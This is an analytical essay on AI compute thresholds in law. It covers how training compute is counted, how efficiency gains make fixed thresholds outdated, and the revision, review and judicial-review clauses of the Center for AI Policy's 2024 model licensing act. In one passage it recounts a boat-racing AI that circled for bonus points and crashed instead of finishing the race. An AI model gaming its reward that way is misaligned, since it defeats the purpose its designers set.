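# Revising AI Compute Thresholds as Training Becomes More Efficient

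## Compute thresholds and why they go out of date

A compute threshold is a legally set amount of computing power. Developers who use more than that amount to train an AI model take on extra duties, such as notifying a government office, testing the model for dangerous abilities or applying for a permit. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). President Biden also used 10^26 in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked on taking office.

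A compute threshold written into a statute stays the same while the technology advances, so several licensing bills let a regulator change it later. How that power should work depends on what the threshold measures.

### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has traveled, as opposed to its speed.

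Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use Nvidia's A100 chip as an example. It can perform 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. In a week, one chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so ten thousand chips would need about a year to reach 10^26.

That assumes chips run at full speed, which they never sustain for long. The formula in guidelines under the EU's AI Act therefore multiplies four quantities: the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip, and utilization, which is the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. *Thomson (2026)*, a technical paper on a family of language models, follows this method and puts utilization at about 0.85 in one stage of training and 0.35 in another. The same machines running for the same number of days can thus yield compute totals that differ more than twofold.

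Lawmakers also have to decide which stages of training count toward the compute total. After the main training run, known as pre-training, developers refine a model through fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count pre-training alone, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. California's SB 53, in the copy at Counsel Stack, counts the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The broader count looks safer, because Heim and Koessler themselves say that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute.

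### Why lawmakers use it as a stand-in for danger

A developer chooses a model's architecture and training data before the run begins, and those choices determine the number of operations. Since a leading run takes tens of thousands of chips and millions of dollars, the company has to calculate this number for its own budget anyway. A regulator can ask for it in advance and, for example, require good security before the company starts training a model that others might try to steal.

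Compute can be measured sooner than the alternatives. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, or count its users until it is on the market. Outsiders can also check compute fairly easily, because a cloud provider can see how much a customer used without seeing how the model works.

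Compute is more loosely linked to danger. More compute reliably lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions, in patterns researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater potential for harm, but each step can fail. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Harm also depends on who uses a model and how well others can defend themselves.

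In 2024, Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and proposed using it only as a first filter. A threshold would pick out the few models worth a closer look, and tests of those models would then determine which safeguards their developers needed. Compute suited this role because it was easy to calculate and hard to manipulate. With given methods, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, whereas a developer can tune a model to do badly on a test. Compute also tracked training costs. They estimated that the computing for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, so a high threshold left universities and small firms alone.

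The EU's law roughly follows this approach, since a company whose model exceeds the threshold may still argue that it poses no systemic risk. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommended using compute only as an initial screen and never on its own. The researcher Sara Hooker was already more doubtful in 2024 and warned that such thresholds might soon become obsolete.

### An example of a tier system

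Some proposals use compute to sort models into classes, or concern tiers, each with its own duties. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published one in April 2024 as model legislation, a ready-made draft for Congress to take up. Its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act would have set up a new federal agency to regulate AI systems by level of risk, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024). The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through the draft clause by clause and quoted its definitions, which come to this:

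| Tier | Which systems belong to it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Final training run under 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 FLOP, with no ground for a higher tier | Register the training plan beforehand and test the system every month |
| High concern | Any ability that could pose major security risks, or abilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain separate permits for the hardware, the training, the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the deployment |

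A further tier above these would have brought more countermeasures. Compute determines only a system's initial classification. A system moves from medium to high concern based on its abilities. If it scored 80% on any of the listed benchmarks during the monthly tests, the developer would have to stop training and report it.

The draft says that a system is low-concern below 10^24 FLOP "initially", which leaves room for the agency to revise the threshold. The number was cautious even then. Heim and Koessler placed the frontier of mid-2024 between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and they wrote that a threshold in the band below gives a wide margin of safety but burdens developers whose models turn out to be harmless. Thezvi considered the number too low. A year later, the group's 2025 draft used spending instead of compute, exempting developers who spend less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI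 Policy, 2025).

### How the line loses its target

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. It improves as researchers find better architectures and training methods and make better use of data.

Under the 2024 draft, a model that needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP last year would be of medium concern, and its developer would have to register it and test it monthly. If another company used better methods this year to build a model with the same capabilities using a third of the compute, about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, that model would be just as dangerous, but its developer would have no duties under the draft.

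Models just under a fixed compute threshold become more capable as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C* / *g*^*t* after *t* years. With *g* = 3, after two years a model just under the unchanged 10^24 limit would match one that needed 9 × 10^24 operations when the drafters set the threshold, which is nearly the frontier of 2024. A factor of 3 is at the low end of published estimates, which run up to 60 according to *The Closing Window (2026)*.

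The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification." In its article *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the term covers any legal rule that relies on a proxy that does not serve its purpose. The term "misspecification" comes from technical AI safety, where the standard example is a boat-racing game. OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI for points, assuming it would earn them by finishing the race, but it learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses while crashing into other boats.

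A rule can be under-inclusive, leaving out cases that its purpose covers, or over-inclusive, taking in cases that its purpose does not. The article takes these terms from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer and illustrates them with a rule, made famous by H.L.A. Hart, that bans vehicles from a park. If the aim is to spare visitors diesel fumes, the ban is over-inclusive, because many vehicles emit none. If the aim is to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive, because most loudspeakers are not in cars.

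Any clear rule will fit some cases badly. Drivers and police can apply a 55 mph speed limit far more easily than an order to drive safely, although some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. Similarly, a compute threshold has not failed merely because one risky model falls below it. The concern is that the mismatch grows every year the threshold stays the same.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took "considerably less", as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), and the count includes the work done after pre-training. These models fall below the California and New York thresholds, so they are a current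 example of under-inclusion.

Anthropic called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it backed SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, because the higher threshold alone can miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes this policy conclusion to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

Anthropic has a stake in where the threshold is set, but lowering it seems to go against the company's interest. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most rivals, since the company believes it trains more efficiently. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the word "most" in the statement leaves room for the company's largest models to exceed 10^26. One such model would be enough to make Anthropic a "frontier developer" under SB 53, so the gap in California concerns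 particular models more than the company as a whole.

Heim and Koessler give two causes of over-inclusion, growing budgets and better knowledge. The compute behind notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the amount of compute that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips had been doubling about every two years. Startups and universities can eventually afford a run that only a few rich laboratories could afford when a law passed, and they then have to comply with rules written for much larger developers. Better knowledge takes longer to have an effect. Regulators cover many models because they might be dangerous, and if years of testing show that models of a certain size do little harm, the duties on them become a needless burden.

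The budget argument is the weaker of the two as a reason to think models above the threshold are harmless. Cheaper chips don't make models safer, and with better algorithms, a 10^25 FLOP training run produces a more capable model each year. Growing budgets certainly put more developers above the threshold, which raises the cost of compliance and oversight, but judging whether their models are harmless requires knowledge about risk.

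Both complaints appear in the current American debate. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10^25 cutoff would burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27, about 100 times the cutoff. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, though not his point about smaller developers. If some models that push the frontier take less than 10^26, the proposed cutoff is less than a factor of ten below them.

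The LawAI article argues that a compute threshold usually becomes both too broad and too narrow over time, because crossing it gets cheaper while the models below it grow more capable. The article cites US export controls on supercomputers as a precedent. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed that mark, and the controls began to hurt American sellers without protecting anyone, so officials raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link many cheap, uncontrolled machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, which no limit on single machines could prevent. The measure nevertheless stayed in force until 2006.

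Repeatedly raising the number did not save that rule, partly because what it measured no longer mattered. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric as well as updating its value. Where compute remains the metric, drafters can keep a threshold current in three main ways. Automatic adjustment, sometimes called a ratchet, moves the threshold by a formula or a calendar without a new decision. A sunset clause makes the rule lapse on a set date unless someone renews it. Agency discretion lets a regulator decide whether, when and how far to change the number.

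## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

Revising a compute threshold requires an estimate of the efficiency factor, *g*, by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it with a graph of capability against training compute, where each better method, such as filtering out poor training data, shifts the whole line left.

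Published estimates of *g* range from around 3 to around 60, and much of that gap comes from differences in what each method counts as an improvement.

### What different values of *g* imply

If a capability takes *C*₀ operations today, the compute it takes after *t* years is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*

A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need a ninth of that, 1.1 × 10^25, after two years at *g* = 3, and a thirty-sixth, 2.8 × 10^24, at *g* = 6. The table adds the highest published estimate of *g* and shows how soon the requirement would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below 10^24, where the medium-concern tier began in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft.

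| *g* | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until it drops below 10^25 | Time until it drops below 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months | 1.1 years |

By the same formula, at *g* = 3, matching the frontier models of mid-2024 two and a half years later would take between 6 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25 to 10^26. Models matching the weaker ones would already fall in the 2024 draft's low-concern tier. At *g* = 6, so would models matching nearly all of them.

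### Estimates from published models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compiles data on about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that had scores on a few standard texts, taken from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English prose. The scores measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text and can be converted into its loss, where lower is better. The paper also records each model's publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and amount of training data.

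They then fitted a scaling law to these figures. In the form they mostly used, it reads

*L* = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of data. The other letters are constants that the fit determines. This equation cannot explain why a newer model does better than an older one of the same size. The team therefore let *N* and *D* grow with each year of publication, as if newer models had more parameters and more data than they really had. The growth that best fits the scores shows how fast methods improved. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two growth rates together give the growth in "effective" compute.

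By this calculation, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months. A halving time of *h* months gives *g* = 2^(12/*h*), which is about 2.7 here, though people usually round it to 3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to *g* between 5.3 and 1.8.

The estimate also covers only pre-training. It leaves out fine-tuning, prompts that make a model reason step by step, and search methods that help a trained model solve problems, all of which make models more capable.

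Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability more directly, through benchmarks, which are standard tests such as sets of math or coding problems. One benchmark can only tell models apart within a narrow range, since weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. The team therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. They gave each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and assumed that

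score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and α reflects how widely a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to all the real scores at once gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

Using this scale, the team estimated *g* at about 6, roughly twice the earlier figure. Part of the difference is probably because benchmarks test finished models, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the scores include improvements that a test of text prediction misses. A weakness of the scale is that it treats capability as a single number. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than the formula predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark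 that uses images.

The highest estimate in *The Closing Window*, 60-fold a year, matches a post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute that later developers need to reach a level that a leading model reached first. The post groups models by benchmark score and follows each group over time, and in three of the groups the compute needed fell 16- to 26-fold a year. A commenter found those figures reasonable for the compute needed to reach a benchmark score but thought they overstated algorithmic progress. Newer models may have seen the test questions during training, and training in step-by-step reasoning raises benchmark scores in particular.

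The right estimate for a regulator depends on the law's purpose. If the law targets models that can do dangerous things, improvements made after pre-training matter about as much as those made during it, so the threefold figure is too low. The 60-fold figure is probably too high, because gains that appear only on the test do not make a model more dangerous. The sixfold estimate is less affected by both problems, but it is still an average over general skills.

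### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. It measured each one straight after pre-training, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the losses against the models' release dates for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines, which met in February 2026. The loss dropped by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model that OpenAI's data also include.

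By contrast, the scaling law above implies that the line should flatten if budgets and methods improve steadily, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

The sevenfold figure describes the slope of the loss and does not mean that *g* rose sevenfold, because loss falls when a company uses more compute as well as when it uses better methods. Calculating *g* from this plot would require knowing how much compute each model took and how loss varied with compute under the older methods. The evidence also comes from only one company and one kind of text, and the steeper line covers less than a year.

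In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offered an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the methods it had saved up, and then trained several larger models in quick succession. gw does not claim to be certain of this but considers it the default explanation.

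If gw is right, the steep line reflects both a one-time release of stored-up improvements and larger training runs, and it should become less steep once OpenAI has used up both. A regulator who estimated the yearly rate from 2026 alone would then expect too much progress, while an estimate from the slow years before would have been too low.

### What Anthropic's disclosure adds

Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models were trained with under 10^26 operations. This is only an upper bound, so nobody can calculate *g* from it. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had usually been too high. Researchers outside the companies often have to guess these totals, and overestimating a new model's compute makes progress look slower than it is. If a researcher believes that a new model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP when it really took 10^26, they will estimate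 the efficiency gain at a third of its true size.

One such guess came from Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post. Nesov had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, the work of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the estimated number of chips.

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Ho and colleagues had found that growth in compute contributed more from 2012 to 2023. Anthropic itself seems to have expected bigger models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a note by the academic Ethan Mollick, whom the company had told that Claude Sonnet 3.7 used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that much larger models would follow. Nearly two years later, most of Anthropic's new models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

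Whether these models fall below a legal threshold depends on how the law counts compute. Anthropic's total and California's SB 53 agree on the most important point, since both include compute used after pre-training.

The number format could still make a difference. Chips can do arithmetic with 16-bit numbers or with 8-bit numbers, which are faster but less precise. Nesov notes that Anthropic did not specify which format its total refers to. The 8-bit format is usually twice as fast on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 times as fast on the new Rubin chips. Two companies could therefore use the same number of Rubin chips for the same number of days and report totals that differ more than fourfold. Under a threshold that simply counts operations, the company using 8-bit numbers would count as the larger developer.

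Engineers also work to keep ever faster chips busy, and this kind of progress hardly shows up in *g*. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a company whose chips reach the same share of their peak speed as last year appears to have made no progress, although its engineers may have worked all year to keep that share from falling. This omission doesn't matter for a compute threshold, because keeping chips busier shortens a run without changing the number of operations it takes.

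Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on compute totals that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

### Why one rate may not exist

Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that better methods save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones, whereas the formula *C*₀ / *g*^*t* applies the same saving to both. The experiments started from LSTMs, the type of network that many language models used before the transformer, and added later innovations. For small models, the innovations together cut the compute needed to match a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP by a factor of about 8. At 10^16 FLOP, the factor could be about 20. The gains at the scale of 2023's models were far larger, and 72% of them,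 measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. Progress of this kind comes in jumps separated by long periods of small refinements.

These experiments used about a billion times less compute than the models that licensing bills cover, so they cannot show how strong the effect is between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how the effect could distort an estimate of *g*. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3. But at 10^25 FLOP, the 2026 methods only match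 what the 2025 methods achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain at that scale is 2.5.

Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development, but the arithmetic matters for thresholds too. To keep catching models as capable as the 2025 one, a regulator has to know how little compute the 2026 methods need to match it. In this example they need somewhat more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas dividing by the company's reported gain of about 3 would give 3 × 10^24. Each new method may save less as the compute needed for an old capability shrinks, so a threshold that falls at a rate measured on the largest models could drop too fast and catch weaker models than the law was meant to cover.

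Rates also differ by task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress and found that three sped up around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing at run time, and models that write out their reasoning. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. In WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Licensing bills are concerned with particular abilities, such as help with making weapons, and the compute needed for those may fall faster or slower than an average over general benchmarks.

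Reinforcement learning can also raise capability without changing pre-training loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they are 0.74 apart, more than a year of progress at the frontier. An estimate of *g* based on loss alone would have missed this improvement. So would any other measure that stops at pre-training, including perplexity, a form of loss that some AI researchers now propose as a basis for limits on AI.

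### Capability that a training count misses

A count that covers every stage of training would include the reinforcement learning behind o3, but it can still miss capability that comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a company spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model and then uses its answers to train a small one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the small model can acquire much of the large one's ability while its own training compute stays below the EU's threshold. The regulator would still know about this company, because the large model is above the threshold. But if another company trains on the large model's public answers, it may never build a model large enough for a regulator to notice.

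Distillation also complicates the estimates of catch-up progress. A company that distills a leader's model can reach the same score with little compute of its own, but only because the leader used a great deal first. Some models in Anthropic's disclosure may also have benefited from distillation. Nesov suggests that one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, might owe part of its ability to distillation from the larger Mythos 5. If so, its low compute total is evidence of what a company can do once it has a bigger model, and weaker evidence of what a newcomer could do with the same compute.

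*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to stay under a training threshold, based on work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, or expand a trained model into a larger one. California's law guards against some of this by adding the compute from later fine-tuning to the original run's total. The fourth way is to use more compute when running the model, which no training count includes.

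A trained model can do better by answering a question many times and keeping the best answer, or by reasoning for longer before it replies. Ansari estimates, using illustrative numbers, that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model uses more compute at run time. Training is a one-time cost, but a user pays for run-time compute with every question. *The Closing Window* adds that if dangerous abilities required a great deal of run-time compute, only large data centers could supply it, and a government could still watch for misuse by monitoring them.

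Lowering the training threshold would do little about this route. With Ansari's numbers, even if a regulator cut the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, the smaller model would still be a factor of ten below it.

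## Revision clauses in safety advocates' licensing drafts

A compute threshold starts to go out of date as soon as the drafters choose the number, so it may already be too high when the law takes effect. Advocates still want thresholds in statute because statutes last. Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, points out that a new president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, as Trump did with Biden's, while Congress very rarely repeals its own laws. But Congress also rarely corrects its laws, so the drafters have to give someone else the power to change the numbers. How well that works depends on who holds the power, what they can change and in which direction, how often they must review the numbers, what evidence they have, and who can stop them.

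The Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have given the power to revise compute thresholds to the administrator of a new agency, which the center's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint the administrator with Senate confirmation. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI laboratory in the previous three years.

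### Tiers defined by danger, with a number on top

The 2024 act defines its tiers by what systems can do. Low-concern systems "do not have any capabilities that are likely to pose major security risks." Medium-concern systems have a small chance of acquiring such a capability. The draft's examples of threats include bioweapons, cyberattacks and fully autonomous artificial agents.

A second sentence provides that a system below 10^24 FLOP "shall be deemed" low-concern "initially." In law, deeming something true means treating it as true whether or not it is, so a developer below the threshold doesn't have to show that its system is harmless.

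Under this arrangement, the administrator can replace an outdated number without changing the tier's definition, and can use that definition to see what the new number is supposed to achieve. If the draft gave only a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, two administrators could reasonably disagree about whether it was meant to follow dangerous capabilities or the largest training runs.

The definition uses the word "initially" but gives no date on which the figure stops applying. If the figure lapsed without a replacement, developers would have to judge before training whether a system had a small chance of becoming dangerous, a guess the figure was meant to spare them. In practice, it would probably stay in force until the administrator issued a new one.

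The wording also has a gap. Suppose a system trained with 7 × 10^23 FLOP turns out to be able to help someone make a bioweapon. It fits the description of a high-concern system, which has no minimum amount of compute, but the law also deems it low-concern because it is below 10^24 FLOP. Unlike the medium-concern definition, the low-concern definition has no exception for systems that meet a higher tier's criteria. A court might decide that the danger matters more than the amount of compute, but it would first have to hear about the system, and only developers in the medium tier have to run monthly tests. Copying the exception into the low-concern definition would settle the legal question but would not help identify such systems.

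### The yearly review

The draft requires the administrator to review the thresholds for high concern by September 1 each year and to fix any that are not adequate. Thezvi argued that the test should be whether a threshold is "adequate and necessary." Under the draft, a threshold that no longer makes sense could stay in place.

The objection is right about the duty, because an adequate threshold is one that gives enough protection, and a threshold that is far too strict does that. For example, if years of testing showed that systems scoring 85% on one of the listed benchmarks did no harm, the 80% threshold for high concern would still be adequate, and the administrator would have no duty to raise it. If a system scoring 70% turned out to be dangerous, the administrator would have to lower the threshold.

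Another clause in the center's model legislation refers to definitions that "adequately protect against major security risks," which suggests that "adequate" means protective enough. The word could also mean "suited to its purpose," in which case a needlessly strict threshold would be inadequate too.

Despite this objection, the 2024 act could also become less strict. The review provision specifies when the administrator must make a change, but it doesn't forbid other changes. According to thezvi's account of the rulemaking sections, the administrator can also update technical definitions by rule, and that power would cover relaxing a threshold.

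One part of the high-concern definition relaxes without any decision by the agency. It covers systems whose capabilities are "at or very near the frontier of AI development," on the ground that nobody yet fully understands the threats they pose. This frontier-relative threshold is measured in capability instead of compute, and it rises as the best systems improve. A system that was near the frontier in 2024 is no longer near it two years later, so it drops out of the definition unless it has a dangerous capability of its own.

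The review also seems to cover the wrong thresholds. It applies to those for high concern, which the draft states in terms of capabilities and test scores. Better training methods don't make those thresholds out of date, because a score of 80% is still 80% however much compute the system took to train. Efficiency gains do erode the 10^24 line between low and medium concern, but the draft sets no yearly deadline for that line. The administrator may revise it, but a busy or unwilling administrator could leave it unchanged for years.

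A deadline would not keep that line accurate all year either. If the administrator set it correctly every September 1, it would be too high by a factor of almost *g* by the end of the following August. The administrator could compensate by setting the line lower than the evidence that day supported, to make it right on average over the year. At *g* = 3, that means dividing by about 1.7, the square root of 3.

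A revision clause also needs to specify which risks a threshold must be "adequate" for. A single threshold of 10^24 FLOP has to cover bioweapons, cyberattacks and autonomous agents, though the compute needed for each may fall at a different rate. In comments published by LawAI (2025), researchers praised a draft report for California because it recognized that models and their risks vary and so call for different policies with different criteria for inclusion. By that reasoning, a review should assess whether the threshold is adequate for each risk separately. If one threshold still had to cover them all, the risk requiring the lowest threshold would set it, making it over-inclusive for the others.

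The yearly review is one of several places where the requirements can change. The agency would also score each permit application and update the scoring criteria at least once a year. An administrator could therefore make permits for high-concern systems harder or easier to get without changing any threshold, and anyone who tracked only the thresholds could miss most of what the agency was doing.

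### How Congress and the courts could respond

In the United States, an agency that changes a threshold normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and issue a final version. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a major rule then can't take effect for 60 days, and Congress can cancel it by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can veto the resolution, so Congress seldom cancels a rule while the president who wanted it is still in office.

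Section 6 of the 2024 act would let the administrator skip the wait by telling Congress in writing that delay would get in the way of reducing or containing "a major security risk." Existing law already has an exception for emergencies, but it leaves the decision to the president. Congress could still cancel the rule afterwards.

Ordinary efficiency gains would hardly justify using this power. In 60 days, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 1.2 at *g* = 3 and 1.3 at *g* = 6, which is less than the uncertainty in most compute totals. Skipping the wait would matter far more after a sudden discovery, such as testers finding that a class of systems below the threshold could carry out a serious cyberattack.

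The second change concerns rules that Congress has already rejected. The Congressional Review Act forbids an agency to reissue a rejected rule in substantially the same form. Under the 2024 act, a new rule would count as different if it changed at least one material threshold or consequence by 20% or more. Suppose the agency lowered the threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP and Congress rejected the rule. The agency could then issue a new rule with a threshold of 3.6 × 10^23. At *g* = 3, that difference equals about two months of progress, and it is much smaller than the differences that come from how a company counts its compute.

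This provision doesn't require the new rule to be milder. If Congress rejected a threshold, the agency could respond with one at 2.4 × 10^23, 20% stricter than the one rejected. A 20% change might make sense for a fine or a fee, but it means very little for compute, which people measure in powers of ten.

Thezvi, who defended most of the draft, wanted this provision removed. Thezvi proposed instead that an agency be required to flag any new rule that might be substantially similar to a rejected one, and Congress could then send it back or decide that it had changed its mind. That would leave the judgment with Congress. Replacing a rejected threshold would also take longer, which matters most when Congress rejected the threshold for reasons unrelated to the number.

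The section's strongest provision limits judicial review. A court could not weaken or set aside a rule that tightens a definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI without "clear and convincing evidence" either that undoing the rule would not pose major security risks or that the administrator had no authority to make it. Courts ordinarily ask whether an agency acted reasonably and explained itself, so an agency can lose because its reasoning was poor. Here, unless the administrator lacked authority, the challenger would have to prove that removing the rule was safe, which would be very hard for systems whose threats nobody fully understands.

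A rule that raised a threshold would get no such protection. A group that thought the new threshold was too high could challenge it under the ordinary standard and win if the agency had explained its decision badly. The draft lets the agency move a threshold in either direction, but raising it carries more legal risk than lowering it. One critic called the section a "one-way ratchet" because the agency would have almost unlimited authority to make permits harder to get but would have to make formal findings to make them easier to get.

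This supports thezvi's objection better than the yearly review does. An administrator deciding whether to relax a needless threshold would see no duty to do so and a fair chance of losing in court if they did. Leaving the threshold alone would not hurt the agency, since developers bear the burden.

The checks inside the agency also favor caution. Jules Robins, who read the draft after thezvi asked for volunteers, welcomed that a second official would have legal standing to contest an agency head who was not cautious enough. Robins didn't mention anyone with standing to contest an agency head for being too cautious. Developers could presumably do so, since they can appeal a refused permit to a board and then to the courts, but an appeal about one permit would not necessarily address the threshold that made the permit necessary.

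A reasonable argument for this design is that missing a dangerous system could cause an irreversible catastrophe, whereas a needless permit delays a developer and costs it money. If the two errors are that unequal, the law should make the first one harder to commit. This argument supports a strong presumption in favor of safety, but it doesn't support keeping a threshold that everyone, including the agency, considers pointless. Adding "and necessary" to the review would address that case and keep the presumption.

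Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote that the section tried in six paragraphs to avoid any potential checks from Congress or the courts. That overstates it, because Congress could still cancel rules and courts could still stop the administrator from exceeding the law. But both checks would be weaker than usual. The act instructs readers to interpret it "broadly" when the extent of its delegated powers is in question.

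### What the agency would know

The 2024 act would, as a by-product, produce some of the evidence needed to estimate *g*. Developers registering training plans for medium-concern systems would have to state the maximum compute they planned to use, where they would train and how the system scored on the agency's benchmarks. With a few dozen registrations a year, the agency could plot capability against compute and see how the curve shifted.

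The agency would have better data than outside researchers, because developers would supply the compute figures. It could also choose benchmarks that measure the dangers the law addresses, instead of relying on an average over general skills.

But the data would cover only systems above the threshold, and systems just below it would show whether it is too high. The agency would have to infer what those systems could do from the ones just above the threshold. If systems trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP began to score 75% on a dangerous-capability benchmark, up from 40% the year before, the agency could reasonably suspect that systems slightly below the threshold had improved about as much. It would learn about new methods later if small developers used them first.

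The draft's provisions for tracking high-performance AI hardware would help a little. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 5,300 A100 chips at full speed for one week, or 440 for twelve weeks. A registry could show who owned that many chips, but not what they had trained.

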